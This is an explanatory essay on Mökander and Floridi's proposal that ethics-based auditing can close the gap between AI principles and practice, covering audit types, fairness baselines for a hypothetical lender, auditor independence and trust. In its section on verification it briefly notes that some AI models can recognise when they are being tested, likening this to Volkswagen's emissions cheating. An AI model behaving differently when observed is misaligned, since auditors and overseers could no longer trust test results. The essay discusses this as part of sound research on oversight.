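# Ethics-based auditing as a bridge from AI principles to practice: Mökander and Floridi's thesis

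## The gap between AI principles and practice

Ethics-based auditing is a structured check on whether an organisation, or an AI system it builds or uses, behaves consistently with stated ethical principles. Mökander and Floridi (2021) argued in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, a commentary in *Minds and Machines*, that such audits can help turn AI principles into practice, provided they run independently of the audited organisation's day-to-day management.

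In the few years before the commentary, governments, companies, universities and non-profits published many documents setting out principles that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and human dignity. Following these principles was voluntary, and according to the commentary, industry lacked useful tools and incentives for turning them into criteria that anyone could check. The result is the principle-to-practice gap, in which organisations agree on principles but do not follow them when building and using AI, either because they do not know how or because nobody makes them.

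### Five principles and a fragile agreement

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 initiatives had published such principles. Google, IBM, Microsoft and an expert group of the European Commission all had their own. In May 2019, the 36 member countries of the OECD and six others adopted a common set. Three days later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by the Chinese science ministry, released fifteen very similar principles.

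The wording varies, but the documents broadly converge on five principles, a grouping Floridi helped to draw up. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) put them this way: AI should benefit people and the environment (beneficence), be robust and secure (non-maleficence), respect human values (autonomy), be fair (justice), and be explainable, understandable and accountable (explicability). The first four come from medical ethics. Morley and colleagues treat the fifth, explicability, as a second-order principle that matters largely because of its links to the other four.

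A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that no single principle appeared in all of them. Morley and colleagues call the consensus fragile, because the same term may mean different things in different documents and no law stops a company or country from switching to a more convenient set of principles.

Floridi calls two of the abuses this invites *ethics shopping* and *ethics bluewashing*. Ethics shopping means mixing and matching principles from the many on offer to justify what an organisation already does. Ethics bluewashing means making unsupported or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is. It depends less on a wide choice of principles than on nobody checking. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) say that the vagueness of the principles leaves room for both. Their paper, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated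 Decision-Making Systems*, is longer than the commentary and contains much of the reasoning behind it.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

AI principles looked promising because they resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which doctors and research ethics committees have used for decades. Mittelstadt objects that the principles worked in medicine because of the conditions around them, and that AI development lacks four of those conditions.

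Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Weighing public against private interests therefore becomes a contest between parties who want different things. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals have budgets and drug companies want profits, but he argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests, whereas the rules for AI are patchy.

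Medicine also has a long history of serious failures and of ethical codes that record the lessons. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi human experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with different histories, and they may never learn how their design choices affected people. Their professional associations' codes are short and theoretical compared with medical ones.

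Third, AI development lacks a proven method for translating principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases have already turned principles into policy, so clinicians rarely have to apply a principle directly. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in academic settings, which are more receptive to moral concerns than companies developing commercial products.

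Mittelstadt's last point concerns legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. The IEEE and the ACM, the two big associations for computing professionals, can expel members, but expelled members can keep working. One study he cites found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour; codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This evidence arguably makes accountability the strongest part of his case, since much of the rest is argument by analogy.

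He also argues that widespread support for a principle does not justify the choices made in applying it. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people can rationally interpret in conflicting ways. To put one into practice, somebody has to turn the principle into a mid-level norm and then into a concrete requirement. Each step involves a new moral choice that needs its own justification.

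Suppose a bank agrees with everyone else that its lending model should be fair. It still has to decide whether that means approving men and women at the same rate, approving the same share of creditworthy men and women, or treating any two similar applicants alike. Mökander and colleagues, in the longer paper, describe definitions of this sort as mutually exclusive. If the bank picks equal approval rates and tolerates a difference of five percentage points, the worldwide consensus on fairness supports neither the definition nor the number. The bank owes a separate argument for each. (An audit needs some such baseline too, and whether it can justify the one it uses is a question for the argument about trust and accountability.)

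Mittelstadt wanted binding and highly visible accountability structures, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Among the requirements that could establish professional norms, he listed transparent ethical review, documentation of models and datasets, and independent ethical auditing. He thus proposed auditing two years before the commentary, though as one of several measures backed by sanctions. He did not conclude that principles are useless, and he ended by calling ethics "a process, not a destination", the same words Mökander and Floridi later used about auditing.

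### The search for usable tools

Morley and colleagues had a different worry, that developers who wanted to act on the principles could not find out how. They cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources to help with ethical questions. In 2019 they searched academic databases and Google for such resources, and reviewed 425 sources from over 1,000 results. They sorted the tools into a grid, with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns: business case, design, gathering training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A developer who wanted to avoid harm could look along the non-maleficence row and find a privacy impact assessment under design, a way of training models to resist hostile inputs under building, and a privacy audit procedure under monitoring.

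The tools were spread very unevenly across the grid. They were most plentiful for explicability at the testing stage, and most of those were statistical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Morley and colleagues suspect that explanation attracts this effort because it looks like a tractable mathematical problem. They doubt that the resulting explanations give people much control over what a system infers about them. The skew may be partly an artefact of the review, which left out most of the literature on statistical fairness. Including it would presumably have added more tools to the justice row.

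They also found that almost none of the tools cover deployment. The tools concentrate on protecting individuals over groups, and few help anyone assess effects on society as a whole. Even individuals can get little protection. If a lender's model turns down a mortgage applicant because of her gender, the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a much higher income, and never mention her gender. Such an explanation would also not reveal a pattern of discrimination across thousands of applicants.

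The tools were also hard to use. Most came with little guidance on how to apply them, and the free software that existed often had limited documentation and required a lot of skill. Little was known about what effect any of the tools would have, because so few had been tested in real working conditions.

*Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Mökander and Floridi co-authored, concluded that almost all the tools are either too flexible or too strict. Flexible tools let developers choose whichever reading of a principle suits them, which is ethics shopping again, while strict tools impose one reading even where society has not agreed on one. Many tools can also show a developer that a dataset is biased, for example, but not what to do about it. The paper proposes splitting the work between an independent ethics board, which sets the process and audits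 the company, and the company's own staff, who interpret the principles for their product.

The same paper replies to critics, including Mittelstadt, who find the principles too vague. It compares principles to a constitution, which nobody faults for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances. This comparison seems half right. A constitution can be abstract because legislatures work out the details and courts enforce them, but Mittelstadt finds no equivalent bodies for AI principles.

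### Why the diagnosis matters

The two accounts overlap, since Mittelstadt counts missing methods among his four weaknesses. But he mainly emphasizes missing institutions and hidden disagreement, while Morley and colleagues emphasize missing tools, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. A well-documented toolkit will change little for an engineer whose manager will not delay a launch. A licensing board could have the power to revoke developers' licenses but still lack a workable definition of a fair lending model. Neither toolkits nor penalties would settle disagreement over what the principles mean.

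The commentary treats voluntary adoption, missing tools and missing incentives as a single gap. The longer paper says slightly more about each. It cites interviews in which software developers considered ethics important in principle but remote from their daily work, and it notes that organisations well aware of the risks may still have conflicting interests. Anyone assessing the thesis therefore has to ask which of these problems an audit would solve.

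### Whether the gap persists

A small survey from around the time of the commentary suggests that many AI practitioners lacked both the tools and the support to put ethical principles into practice. For *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) collected 54 responses from practitioners and interviewed six. About 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but only 13% had used ethical design specifications, although 28% said they would find them useful. Only 6% had used an external ethics audit, and fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern.

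In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before about 2023, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and fairness testing tended to follow a public incident or depend on one motivated colleague. Later studies describe dedicated roles, established testing procedures and toolkits that teams adapt to their own needs.

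Expertise and company priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, even those whose job is responsible AI, often lack the necessary expertise and training. More than 120 also report that companies tend not to prioritise this work over the rest of AI development. These findings closely match the two diagnoses. The counts pool six years of research, mostly interviews with Western practitioners, so they don't show whether either obstacle is shrinking. But Deng and colleagues find the same complaints in recent papers, and they report that generative AI has widened the knowledge gap because practitioners struggle to define a fair output. The wider use of tools has also created problems. In one 2023 study from the set, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the ones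 they picked, which looks like small-scale ethics shopping.

Studies of individual tools support the same conclusion. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas, a one-page sheet of questions from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The Canvas helped people from different professions discuss and assess ethical issues, but limited guidance and organisational barriers left individual users with much of the burden of getting results. Most interviewees championed the tool and seven worked for the institute that publishes it, so less enthusiastic users may well fare worse.

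In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) rebuilt Morley and colleagues' grid as an open-source website and asked 40 autonomous driving companies for feedback, receiving nine responses. Respondents found the site relatable but wanted more detail and examples, and several said the language was still too high-level. Nine responses are weak evidence, but *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a survey whose participants also had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures.

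In the most recent study, *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether "gap" is the right word. They interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking, in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. Nearly everyone in this field shares the purpose, so weak commitment is a poor explanation for inconsistent practice. The interviewees still differed on what acting responsibly required. For instance, developers use some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but these features also occur in consensual sex work. The seemingly technical choice of whether to use them affects who comes under surveillance, and someone whose job is to gather evidence may weigh that differently from someone whose job is to keep survivors safe. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle demands while dealing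 with cases like this, rather than starting with a finished principle and failing to apply it. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot establish how common this is. But it looks like the disagreement Mittelstadt predicted, among people who take their principles seriously, and better tools or stronger incentives alone seem unlikely to resolve it.

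## What ethics-based auditing is

Mökander and Floridi define ethics-based auditing (EBA) as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. In the longer paper, Mökander and colleagues specify "present or past behaviour". An auditor can therefore report how a lending model treated last year's applicants or how it handles test cases today, but a forecast of how it will treat next year's applicants falls outside the definition.

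An ethics-based audit, as Mökander and Floridi define it, uses ethical principles as its standard. They chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because an "ethical audit" could also mean an audit conducted ethically, or an ethical use of AI in auditing.

The entity, or auditee, can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, so the term is very broad. A process audit examines a company's rules, roles and records without testing its AI systems, while a technical audit examines a system's code, data or outputs. Some audits look only at paperwork. For example, *ES-Trace* (2026) presents a method for tracing public documents to audit what the publishers of code-writing models disclose about matters such as labour rights and intellectual property.

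"Structured" means the auditor follows a protocol and leaves a record. In the frameworks that Mökander and colleagues reviewed, the auditor typically describes the system's purpose, sets the criteria, discloses who is involved and what data they use, and assesses the effects on people. The auditor then weighs the benefits against the remaining risks, checks reliability and safety, documents the results, and repeats the audit periodically.

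The criteria come early because an audit needs a baseline that exists before anyone looks at the results. The definition leaves the choice of criteria open, so an organisation can adopt the OECD's principles or the EU expert group's guidelines, or write its own, as long as they are "coherent and justifiable". The auditor then compares behaviour with that baseline. But the commentary also describes EBA as a way to identify and communicate "whichever normative values are embedded in a system". That seems to be a different activity, since one can describe a system's values without comparing them to anything.

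The auditor may be a government body, an outside contractor or a department of the same company, as long as the audit is independent of day-to-day management. According to the longer paper, this independence makes collusion less likely and keeps clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Management remains responsible for the system. The auditor verifies management's claims and checks that the records could be used to answer questions from public authorities or from people affected by a decision. *Auditing large language models* (2023), which Mökander co-wrote, is stricter and requires external auditors for such models, because internal teams may collude and executives may ignore findings that threaten the business.

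EBA concerns what organisations ought to do beyond complying with existing law. Mökander and colleagues call it "soft yet formal" because no law compels it, but the organisation officially adopts and documents the procedure.

### Three ways to audit a lender

The commentary lists three types of audit, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical lender that uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan.

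A functionality audit examines the rationale behind the decisions by asking what the model predicts and why the lender wants to predict it. The auditor might find that the lender tells customers the model estimates their ability to repay, when it estimates profit and so favours people who run up late fees. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code and might discover that the program treats a missing income figure as zero. An impact audit examines which applicants are turned down, how often, and how badly it hurts them.

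Mökander and colleagues recommend combining the three, and a mathematical result supports this. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed that two systems can produce identical statistics on groups, decisions and outcomes even though their underlying causes differ and one may seem fair and the other unfair. An impact audit that uses only those statistics cannot distinguish them, so someone also has to examine what the inputs mean and why the lender uses them.

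Code audits have lost more of their usefulness than the other types. The code of an old rule-based system contains its decision rules, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. For language models, *Auditing large language models* replaces code review with questions about design, training data and benchmark performance. Looking inside the network offers only limited help. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined which neurons in a small open model responded to moral dilemmas, and only about 5% of the entries it kept had descriptions related to ethics. The paper warns against concluding that ethics plays a small part, since neurons that respond to medical or legal content may well contribute to moral judgments about such cases.

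### How the baseline decides the verdict

Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 in group B, of whom 30 would. Its model predicts repayment perfectly. The auditor could apply either of two fairness tests from the earlier bank example, both of which Hardt and colleagues define formally. Demographic parity requires the two groups to have equal approval rates, while equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay.

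| Lending policy | Approval rate, A and B | Approval among repayers, A and B | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 60% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 0 of 90 |
| Approve 45 in each group, repayers first | 45% and 45% | 75% and 100% | 15 of 90 |
| Approve 60 in each group, repayers first | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30 of 120 |

If the lender approves everyone who would repay and no one else, it passes the test of equal approval among repayers and fails the test of equal approval rates. If it approves 45 people in each group, it fails the first test and passes the second. Fifteen people in group A who would have repaid are refused loans, while fifteen in group B get loans on which they will default. In both cases, the auditor could measure everything correctly and still reach opposite conclusions depending on which test is the baseline.

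Even so, "mutually exclusive" is slightly too strong for these two tests, because the third policy passes both. But with these applicants, any lender that makes loans and passes both tests will see at least a quarter of those loans default.

Hardt and colleagues favour equal approval among repayers, partly because equal approval rates forbid even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. Someone who thinks that the difference in repayment is itself a product of past discrimination may not be persuaded. More measurement won't settle this disagreement. (It would also be hard to get all the measurements, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

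The choice of tools can hide the same kind of decision. In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, who also co-wrote the longer paper on EBA, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) point out that choosing an auditing tool means choosing a type of metric, and with it the scope of the audit. Writing about defence, they propose that an independent board, including representatives of the people affected, interpret the principles first. The lender's auditor would then start with a definition of fairness that somebody had openly defended.

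### What makes an audit good

Mökander and Floridi propose a "gold standard" under which an audit should be continuous, holistic, dialectic, strategic and design-driven. The longer paper adds traceability and accountability, making seven criteria.

In a continuous audit, the auditor must keep monitoring outputs after launch, because systems and their surroundings change. The lender's approval rates in December may be very different from those in March. In a holistic audit, the auditor must also consider the people and institutions around the model and the available alternatives. If the loan officers whom the model replaced were more biased than the model, the auditor should report that.

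"Dialectic" means that the auditor makes sure the right questions come up and, in the longer paper, that they get adequate answers. The auditor works out the answers with the lender's staff instead of checking them against a fixed list. A strategic audit examines policies and incentives. For example, a fairness policy will probably not work well if managers earn bonuses for loan volume alone. A design-driven audit gives developers findings they can use in the next version of the system.

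Traceability requires a log of who decided what during development, so that an auditor can trace a bad outcome to a particular choice. Accountability adds proportional sanctions for unethical behaviour. These sanctions come closest to answering Mittelstadt's complaint that AI developers face few consequences, but auditors usually have no power to impose them. Mökander and colleagues suggest revoking the licences of both auditors and system owners when systems fail, which presupposes a licensing system.

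That proposal is also meant to keep auditors from going easy on their clients. The dialectic approach probably increases this risk, because an auditor who helps the lender develop its methods and redesign its model may be reviewing their own advice the following year. Requiring auditors to be independent of management does not obviously prevent this.

Mökander and colleagues call the seven criteria aspirational and doubt that many audits will meet all of them at once. The criteria therefore describe a good audit, and an audit that falls short of them can still be ethics-based under the definition.

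### How EBA differs from similar mechanisms

An audit has to show whether an organisation does what its code of conduct promises. Certification usually ends with a third party issuing an official document, whereas a company can audit itself for internal purposes and publish nothing. An audit can also supply the evidence for a certificate.

The line between an audit and an impact assessment is less clear. If the lender estimates before launch who might lose access to credit, that forecast falls outside the definition, which covers only present or past behaviour. Checking a year later who actually lost access would be an impact audit. Yet Mökander and colleagues include several impact assessments in their list of EBA frameworks and describe the usual auditing procedure as based on such assessments. In practice, an impact assessment can probably serve as one stage of an audit.

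A legal conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements of a law. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when the longer paper appeared, requires such assessments for high-risk systems. Mökander (2023) says in *Auditing of AI* that the proposal sketched an auditing ecosystem "in all but name", so he regards these assessments as audits. He sorts audits by their baseline into technical, legal and ethics-based ones, and a conformity assessment is a legal audit. He admits that the boundaries are blurry, since legal auditors use technical tests and a system that breaks the law will rarely count as ethical.

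### Three hard cases

Suppose the lender writes a single fairness principle, that its model will never use gender as an input. Its internal audit department, which reports to the board, reads the code and confirms that the model doesn't use gender. Hardt and colleagues explain that this principle is weak because other inputs can predict gender, so a model can discriminate without using gender itself. The review still seems to satisfy every part of the definition. It has an auditee, a procedure, a baseline and an independent auditor, and the principle may even go beyond what the law requires.

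The only obstacle is that the principles must be justifiable, and the longer paper doesn't specify who judges whether they are. Mökander and colleagues accept that EBA is "not morally good in itself" and needs sincere intentions to do any good. That is reasonable, but it means that an outsider learns very little from the claim "we passed an ethics-based audit" until they have seen the baseline. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to test language models for bias, similarly warns that companies might audit only the metrics on which they perform well.

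If a law required the lender to hire an independent auditor and publish its approval rates by group, as New York City requires of employers that use automated hiring tools, the audit would not be ethics-based as Mökander and Axente (2021) define the term in a follow-up to the longer paper. They hold that an ethics-based audit must be voluntary and aim to show adherence to values that go beyond what the law requires.

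The voluntary condition fits poorly with the commentary's proposal that governments authorise independent agencies to conduct ethics-based audits but keep the power to impose sanctions themselves. Whether the baseline goes beyond the law seems a better test than whether the law ordered the audit. If the law sets no maximum gap between groups, the lender can comply with approval rates of 60% and 30%. An auditor who compares those figures with the lender's public promise of equal approval rates is doing ethics-based auditing, whoever ordered the audit.

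The third case, testing chatbots' moral answers, is already called ethics-based auditing. In *Informed AI Regulation*, Chun and Elkins (2024) report what they call an ethics-based audit, in which they gave eight chatbots 14 dilemmas in mid-2023. In one, a repairman could rob a shop to pay for his daughter's surgery. The chatbots had to list the factors on each side, weigh them and choose. GPT-4 gave the most detailed reasoning. Google's Bard assigned 20 points in favour of robbery and 30 against, then called the factors evenly balanced.

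Chun and Elkins cite the commentary, but they quote its sentence about monitoring and documenting outputs rather than its definition. Their test lacks the required baseline, because nobody had decided beforehand which answers would count as acceptable. They also reworded some dilemmas after the first round to make the models disagree more. Their test fits the commentary's looser idea of revealing a system's values, but it doesn't check whether the system is consistent with principles.

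Elkins and Chun's newer study, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), does have a standard, which is that a model's view of an action should stay the same whether the proposal reads "he should rob the store" or "he should not". They collected about 27,000 answers from 16 models. The four small open models agreed with "should" proposals 24% of the time and disagreed with "should not" proposals 77% of the time, so they mostly rejected whatever they read. On the robbery dilemma, American commercial models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store, yet rejected "should not rob" 98% of the time.

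These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The models had to give a verdict before any reasoning, and when human coders read a sample, they found that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not real. A reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was also less than half as sensitive to wording as the ordinary version. The swings are still large enough to cast doubt on any audit that words each question only one way, as the 2023 audit did. A model's explanations may not help much either. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on over 600 trolley problems, dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The models tended to appeal to duties while reasoning and shifted towards consequences when explaining their answers afterwards.

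It is debatable whether the 2026 study counts as ethics-based. A model that recommended robbery under every wording would pass, so the study looks more like a test of technical robustness, which Mökander and Floridi set aside.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to Mökander and Floridi's definition, although it doesn't use the term "ethics-based auditing". It tested models against rules that their own developers had published. The researchers used one model to write 20 test prompts for each rule, then had each developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules about 82% of the time. OpenAI scored 76% and Google 64%, although Google's rules came from a 2022 document for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow. The automated judging is a weak point, since Elkins and Chun found that such judges turned hedged answers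 and refusals into plain verdicts.

One of OpenAI's rules told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording and the judges' overly literal application of it. More precise rules might help, but not every developer's baseline is written that way. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is newer than the document they tested, Anthropic writes that it wants its model to have the "values, knowledge, and wisdom" to behave well in all circumstances. An auditor would have to decide what counts as wisdom before testing for it.

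## The argument that audits build trust and accountability

Mökander and Floridi list six ways ethics-based auditing can help. It can support decision-makers by monitoring outcomes, show people why a system made a decision and how to contest it, and let each sector govern AI in its own way. It can also relieve suffering by anticipating harms, allocate accountability through existing governance structures, and balance conflicts of interest, for example by giving only an authorised third party access to sensitive information.

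They mostly assert these benefits. Each gets a single line, and the only explanation is that audits strengthen trust in institutions and promote procedural regularity, which means that an organisation makes decisions by the same stated and documented procedure each time. In the longer paper, Mökander and colleagues give each benefit a paragraph and some examples, and add that all six are "potential and far from being guaranteed". That paper also contains most of an argument for the benefits, though in scattered pieces. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

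1. Regular, documented procedures reveal how a decision came about.
2. Knowing how it came about shows who is answerable for it.
3. An independent assessor makes the organisation's claims verifiable.
4. Verified claims give people good reason to trust the organisation.
5. Trust and answerability improve conduct, and encourage people to use systems that would benefit them.

Mökander and Floridi's commentary includes a table in which they acknowledge 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, each of which weakens some step in the argument that audits build trust and accountability.

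### What records can reveal

A lender can keep minutes of every meeting and a log of every training run and still not know why its neural network rejected a particular applicant. Mökander and Floridi accept that AI systems can be hard to interpret and that simplified explanations lose information. In the longer paper, Mökander and colleagues respond that people can understand an opaque system through its purpose, inputs and outputs without following the calculation in between. They also cite research that traces most serious errors to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. If so, a record of the lender's requirements for the model may be more useful than examining the network itself.

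This reply is reasonable, but it narrows what the records can reveal. They might show that the lender chose to predict profit instead of repayment, that the head of credit approved this, and that nobody tested the model on applicants over 70. But a rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know why the model rejected her, and the records would not necessarily show that. The benefit promised to individuals therefore has weaker support than the benefits promised to managers and regulators.

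Records also go out of date. Many software teams revise their requirements every few weeks, so last month's documentation may not match the current system. Mökander and colleagues suggest tools that take snapshots of a program during development, but they admit that auditors can't vouch for a version that doesn't exist yet.

Even a complete record may not show who is answerable. Suppose a vendor built the lender's model, a data broker supplied the credit histories, and the lender's own staff set the cut-off score. The log might show that all three acted reasonably and that the combination still harmed people. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that networks of people and machines can jointly cause such outcomes. They want organisations to break their policies down into tasks for which individuals answer, while management stays responsible for the system as a whole. That probably works inside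 one company, but somebody has to assign that responsibility beforehand, since an auditor can't discover it in a log. Between companies, assigning it takes contracts or laws, and Mökander and colleagues count on civil courts to redress harms.

### Whether an auditor can verify the claims

Five of the 16 constraints concern verification. Nobody has settled who should audit whom, auditors may lack access, audits can expose private data, systems may behave differently outside the test, and auditees may cheat.

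Mökander and colleagues argue that ethics-based auditing is infeasible without either strong regulatory compulsion or the cooperation of the system's owner. Auditors need access to systems and data, but companies want to protect trade secrets. An auditor who has no data on applicants' ethnicity, for example, cannot tell whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group. They propose giving third-party auditors secure, privileged access, but note that most auditing schemes at the time did not protect users' data from the auditor.

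The work can also cost more than auditors can afford. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits that METR, an AI evaluator, used to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

Mökander and colleagues illustrate cheating with Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests. The testers could measure everything accurately and still learn little about the cars' emissions on the road. Some AI models can now recognise when they are being tested, which could cause the same problem without anyone at the company intending it. The longer paper recommends monitoring live systems continuously, mainly because laboratory tests predict real behaviour poorly. Continuous monitoring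 should also make cheating harder, because a system that cannot detect when it is being observed has to behave well nearly all the time to pass. However, the auditee often controls the logs, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats whether the auditee could have altered the evidence undetected as a separate test of independence.

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to be lenient. The same paper ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. The highest rank goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by somebody else and has enforceable rights of access. Mökander and Floridi's requirement of independence from day-to-day management is a much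 weaker standard.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that the difference matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and knew their readings might be checked.

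According to the published version of the study, auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the permitted level when the true figure was typically higher. Such audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely favorable picture, according to a Harvard Business School summary. Under the new arrangement, the reports became more accurate and the plants improved their performance. The reform changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the fee alone matters. Fairness is also harder to re-measure than chimney emissions, so an ethics auditor's readings would be harder to check.

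*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from finance and information security, such as auditor pay that doesn't depend on the audit's result, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and restrictions on selling the client other services. Such restrictions would be awkward for the collaborative auditing that Mökander and Floridi propose.

An honest collaborative auditor may still share the developers' blind spots. *Who Audits Whom* models this problem for AI auditors built from the same components as the system they audit. Suppose the developer and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. Then 1% of faults get past both if their misses are independent, and 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. The same arithmetic would apply to a human auditor who absorbed the developers' assumptions while helping them.

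In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Mökander acknowledges the tension and points to the "three lines of defence" model from corporate auditing, in which managers, internal auditors and external auditors have different roles. Internal auditors could then work closely with developers while external auditors kept their distance. He also concludes that ethics-based audits need external auditors, a stricter position than the commentary's. But he advises them to collaborate with the companies they audit, so the roles are less separate than in the model.

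### Comfort and trustworthiness

Even if the auditor verifies the lender's claims, that does not settle whether anyone should trust the lender. In *The Audit Society* (1997), which Mökander discusses in the thesis, the accounting scholar Michael Power described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

In a version of Power's argument published in The Independent, auditing is "largely invulnerable to failure", because few people question audit itself even after a scandal such as the collapse of the bank BCCI. Formal controls also favour what is easy to measure. An ethics auditor might count the developers who have completed a training course, because that is much easier than finding out whether their product treats people fairly.

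Power (2024) later answered critics of this account in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, which describes a model of the audit trail as a "formative process". If keeping records shapes how people work, an ethics-based audit might do some good even when nobody reads the report, but it might equally teach staff to write for the auditor.

Mökander draws a more optimistic lesson from Power. He accepts that auditors may never identify every risk, but argues that systematic audits can still promote trust between parties with competing interests. That trust is a benefit only if it is deserved. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) point out in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* that nobody would suggest more trust would have helped the people Bernie Madoff defrauded of billions.

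In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that audit deserves its link with trust only when it supports and reveals trustworthiness. She asks whether a system of accountability makes people behave in a more trustworthy way, and whether it helps outsiders to place and refuse trust intelligently. Many systems fail the second test even if they pass the first. Hospitals, for instance, ask patients to sign consent forms that few can understand, and a trustworthy doctor may end up less trusted as a result. O'Neill also observes that public trust fell during the decades when accountability became more elaborate, but she treats this as a puzzle that needs research and doesn't claim to have shown that one caused the other.

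Ethics-based auditing struggles to meet O'Neill's second test. Mökander and colleagues think that full transparency about an audit's content may be undesirable, because of privacy and intellectual property, and that what matters is a transparent procedure. But a borrower learns almost nothing about a lender from hearing that its auditor followed an eight-step procedure. Sometimes even the procedure is secret, as Mökander found when he studied an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca. His thesis comes closer to O'Neill's position, since he proposes that anyone who claims to have had an audit should also disclose how the auditor did it, what its limitations were, and how much confidence it justifies.

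O'Neill's distinction also implies that a good audit will sometimes reduce trust, which the six benefits leave out. If a critical report led customers to abandon a discriminatory lender, the audit would have worked. Mökander and colleagues say that audits should reveal when a system is causing harm. But when they discuss trust, they mostly want more of it, because they worry that fear and ignorance will stop societies from using beneficial technology.

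The lender whose only principle was to ignore gender could pass an honest and expert audit every year and still discriminate, because the auditor would verify only that principle. Mökander and colleagues reply that the choice between definitions of fairness matters less than whether the company announces its choice and justifies it publicly. They expect this scrutiny to discourage ethics shopping, and audits to reduce bluewashing by letting companies validate their claims about themselves. Mökander and Floridi hope for resolutions that are "at least publicly defensible", even when imperfect.

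Publishing the baseline helps because critics can then challenge it. But Mittelstadt wanted each choice to be properly justified, and an audit may confirm only that the company published a justification. A borrower who finds that justification weak may have no other lender to turn to.

The baseline may also shift over time. Mökander and colleagues worry that automated systems nudge people's preferences, and that people tend to trust information from machines over their own judgement. If a lender spends five years reading its customers' phone data, the customers whom the auditor consults may stop objecting, and conduct that once failed the audit would pass. Companies can also lower the baseline by using their inside knowledge to obtain weaker standards. This is part of what the authors mean when they list the risk of reinforcing existing power structures as a constraint on audits.

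### Findings that nobody acts on

Mökander and colleagues say that an audit does not specify how decision-makers should act on its findings. Mökander and Floridi add that when an audit reveals flaws, power asymmetries may prevent anyone from correcting them. A lender, for example, could receive a critical report and change nothing.

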